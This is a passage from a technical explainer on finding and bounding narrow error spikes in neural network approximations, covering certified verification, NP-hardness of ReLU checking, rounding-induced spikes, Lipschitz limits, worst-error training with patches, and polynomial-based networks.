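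Gründler and colleagues tested networks with one or two inputs. Most of the deep ones had three hidden layers of 32 units, and the wide ones had a single layer of 200. The largest, a ReLU network with random weights and five hidden layers of 40 units, had only about 6,700 weights and biases. The gap shrank at roughly the predicted geometric rate. They report no running times, so the experiments do not show how long a larger network would take. They say that Taylor models, an older technique for rigorous integration, have been demonstrated on problems with up to about eight variables.

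In one experiment with two inputs, they trained the deep tanh network with weight decay specifically to avoid "spiky approximations", which would have given it a very large derivative norm. They do not say how tall or narrow the spikes were or how often they appeared.

A certified L2 norm accounts for every spike, unlike an estimate from samples, but a narrow spike can contribute very little to it. Norms that include derivatives are more sensitive. For the triangle of height 1 and base 0.0001, the average squared slope is 40,000. In d dimensions, however, the average squared slope of a spike of width w is roughly w^(d−2), so with three or more inputs it shrinks as the spike narrows. A tester concerned with worst-case error should therefore also keep the highest upper limit across all boxes, which bounds the output everywhere.

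### Why exact verification is hard

Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network can produce a certain output is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. This is true even with one hidden layer, as can be shown by encoding a logic puzzle in the network.

Let each input between 0 and 1 stand for a statement, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For a condition such as "a or b or not c", add the term

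ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. For each input x, also add x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The network's output is the sum of all these terms. It reaches zero exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. A verifier that could always decide whether the output reaches zero could therefore solve any such puzzle, and this is a standard NP-complete problem.

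This describes the hardest networks. In a given box, interval bounds often show that most units are always on or always off. The verifier has to consider separate cases only for the undecided units, although just 30 of them can produce up to about a billion combinations. Most of these combinations may be impossible, and good verifiers discard many at a time.

Gründler and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as the state of the art among tools that combine output bounds with such case splitting. These tools typically check robustness, for example whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every small change to one photograph. A small box of inputs leaves fewer units undecided, so a local check can succeed for a network far too large to verify over its whole domain. A successful check does not exclude a spike outside that box, so the size of the largest network a tool has verified is a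 poor guide to whether the tool can rule out hidden spikes.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic and networks that round

Many proofs treat weights and outputs as real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds after each operation. Rounding alone can create a spike. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers:

- The first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.0001).
- The second layer adds 10,000,000 to each and applies the ReLU again.
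- The output is the first result minus the second.

In exact arithmetic, the large numbers cancel and the output is 0.0001 for every x above 0.0001. But single precision can represent only whole numbers near ten million. For x between 0.5 and 0.5001, the first result rounds up to 10,000,001 and the second rounds down to 10,000,000, so the output is 1. Everywhere else it is 0. A correct proof about the real-valued function would not rule out this spike in the running program.

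Biases of ten million are unusual, and rounding errors are usually much smaller than in this example. A verifier can account for rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, in the precision that the deployed network uses. In the example, this gives an output range of −1 to 1, which includes the spike. Because rounding happens after each addition, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total, so a proof must either use the same order as the hardware or cover every possible order.

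### Bounding the error when the target is unknown

The methods above can find a spike in the model but not one in the target, because a spike in the target does not affect the weights. To bound the error, the tester must know something about how the target behaves between the points where its value is known.

One possibility is to use a limit on the target's steepness. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and physical considerations limit the target's constant to 5, the error's constant is at most 15, so the grid method can be applied to the error. This requires evaluating the target at every grid point, which may take more work than any other step.

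A differential equation gives more information, because the residual depends only on the network and the known terms of the equation. Gründler and colleagues computed certified bounds on the average squared residual for a network that solves a differential equation on a square. An earlier method they cite, ∂-CROWN, bounds the worst-case residual. Such bounds would reveal the large residual of the steep tanh network from the previous section, which is below 10⁻³⁹ at every checked point but reaches 5,000 between two of them.

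A user must still convert a bound on the residual into a bound on the error of the solution, which is possible only for some equations and norms. The certified bounds of Gründler and colleagues also cover only the interior of the domain, so the user must check separately that the network has the right values on the boundary.

### Limiting the steepness of a network

A developer can limit a network's steepness during training, for example by rescaling each weight matrix after every update so that it cannot stretch distances by more than a fixed factor. The product of these factors bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. Weight decay discourages large weights but doesn't guarantee any particular limit.

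Such a limit can be very effective for a network with one input variable. Adcock and Dexter's target function with K = 10 has a slope of at most about 68. If a network had the same limit, a spike of height 1 in an otherwise flat region would need a base at least 0.03 wide. About 15 of 1,000 random samples on their interval would fall on that base, so the samples would almost certainly reveal the spike.

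The protection weakens quickly as inputs are added. A network with ten inputs and a Lipschitz constant of 10 can still have a spike of height 1 inside a cube of side 0.2, which a million random samples would miss about 90 percent of the time. A stricter limit would rule out this spike, but it would also prevent the network from reproducing any target steeper than the limit.

### Training on the largest errors

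The largest training error is hard to minimise directly because a single sample determines it, and that sample can change from one step to the next. Mulle, Kang and Gong (2026) tried several indirect methods in *HiPreNets*. They trained a small network on the target, a second on the first network's errors, a third on the errors that remained, and so on. The final model is the sum of these networks.

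They tested this on five formulas from physics with two to six inputs, using a million training points and a million validation points for each. The average error fell reliably with each added network, but the worst-case error fell less evenly. The largest errors were often sharp peaks near the edge of the domain, so these experiments are more about localised errors in general than about spikes hidden among the samples.

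To reduce the peaks, Mulle and colleagues gave more weight in the loss to points with large errors, or drew such points more often during training. Neither method needs new data. The table gives the largest error on the validation points, using models with four networks:

| Formula | Ordinary training | Weighted loss | Weighted sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (2 inputs) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
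| Gravitational force (6 inputs) | 0.000098 | 0.000037 | 0.000087 | 0.00012 |
| Gravitational energy (2 inputs) | 0.00016 | 0.00045 | 0.00025 | 0.00047 |
| Refraction angle (2 inputs) | 0.015 | 0.0081 | 0.0020 | 0.0039 |
| Distance between two points (3 inputs) | 0.0015 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 0.00090 |

No method was best for every formula, and for gravitational energy all three alternatives were worse than ordinary training. Mulle and colleagues suggest that concentrating on a few points with large errors can lead to overfitting.

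They also tried to repair the worst error after training with a "patch", a small network trained on the validation points around the largest error. The patch changes the model's output only in that neighbourhood. For gravitational energy, it reduced the largest error by 93 percent on the validation points, but by only about 11 percent on a million new test points, from 0.00021 to 0.00019.

The patch was trained on the validation points, so the first figure was too optimistic. The validation set also missed the top of the peak, which was about nine times as high on the test points. Mulle and colleagues limit a patch's correction to the largest validation error, because unlimited patches sometimes made enormous corrections at new inputs. With that limit, this patch was too weak to remove the whole peak.

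For the distance formula, a single patch raised the largest test error by 46 percent, from 0.00096 to 0.0014. Mulle and colleagues attribute the failure to large errors in two separate corners of the domain, only one of which the patch covered. This explains why the patch might not help, but not why the error rose. The patch changes nothing outside its neighbourhood, so the new largest error must lie inside it, where the patch made the model less accurate. Two successive patches, the second covering a smaller neighbourhood, reduced the largest test error by about 7 percent.

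For the other three formulas, one patch reduced the largest test error by 24 to 59 percent. When the researchers could generate more data, training the patch on 50,000 new points in its neighbourhood usually worked better. Training on a slightly larger domain than the one in use also reduced errors at the edge. Enlarging the domain too much increased the average error, probably because fewer training points then fell where they were needed.

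All these methods need at least one sample that falls on the spike, because otherwise they have nothing to weight, resample or patch. Wang and colleagues, working on differential equations, trained against a search for the worst input, which can find errors between the original samples. But a search that follows gradients can miss an isolated spike for the same reason that a tester's search does.

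### Networks built from polynomials

If the target is known to be very smooth, a developer can choose an architecture that uses this knowledge. Adcock and Dexter's theorem covers one such architecture, in which the network reproduces fixed polynomials. Its guarantee comes from compressed sensing, which represents the target as a sum of many polynomials, most with coefficients close to zero. It finds coefficients that fit the samples while keeping a weighted sum of their absolute values small, so it can work with fewer samples than polynomials.

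In the network version, training the output layer solves the same problem. With high probability over the random samples, the worst-case error is at most

C · exp(−γ · s^(1/d)),

where s is the number of polynomials that the method can use effectively, and C and γ depend on the target and the number of inputs d. Ignoring logarithms, s grows as the square root of the number of samples. Doubling the exponent therefore takes four times as many samples with one input, but about 65,000 times as many with eight.

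The network matches the guarantee for compressed sensing up to a constant, but Adcock and Dexter do not expect it to do better. It also gives up much of the flexibility that makes ordinary networks attractive, since it can perform well only on targets that suit polynomials. Their experiments compared compressed sensing itself with ordinary ReLU networks, using average L2 error:

| Target | Compressed sensing | Best ordinary networks |
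|---|---|---|
| Very smooth, 8 inputs | Nearly 8 correct digits | At most 3 correct digits |
| Less smooth, 8 inputs | Error of about 0.02 | Error of about 0.004 |
| Sudden jump, 2 or 4 inputs | Does not converge | At most 2 correct digits |

For a smooth target, the theorem rules out a tall spike in the model once there are enough samples. The target itself may still have a spike, because even a very smooth function can have one. For example, 1/(1 + (x/w)²) has a height of 1 and falls to half that at a distance w from its centre. With w = 0.0001, γ is at most about 0.00005. The guaranteed error then shrinks by a factor of e only when s reaches about 20,000, which takes roughly 400 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With far fewer samples, the guarantee is too weak to be useful, and a user who sees only the samples cannot tell that the target has such a narrow spike.
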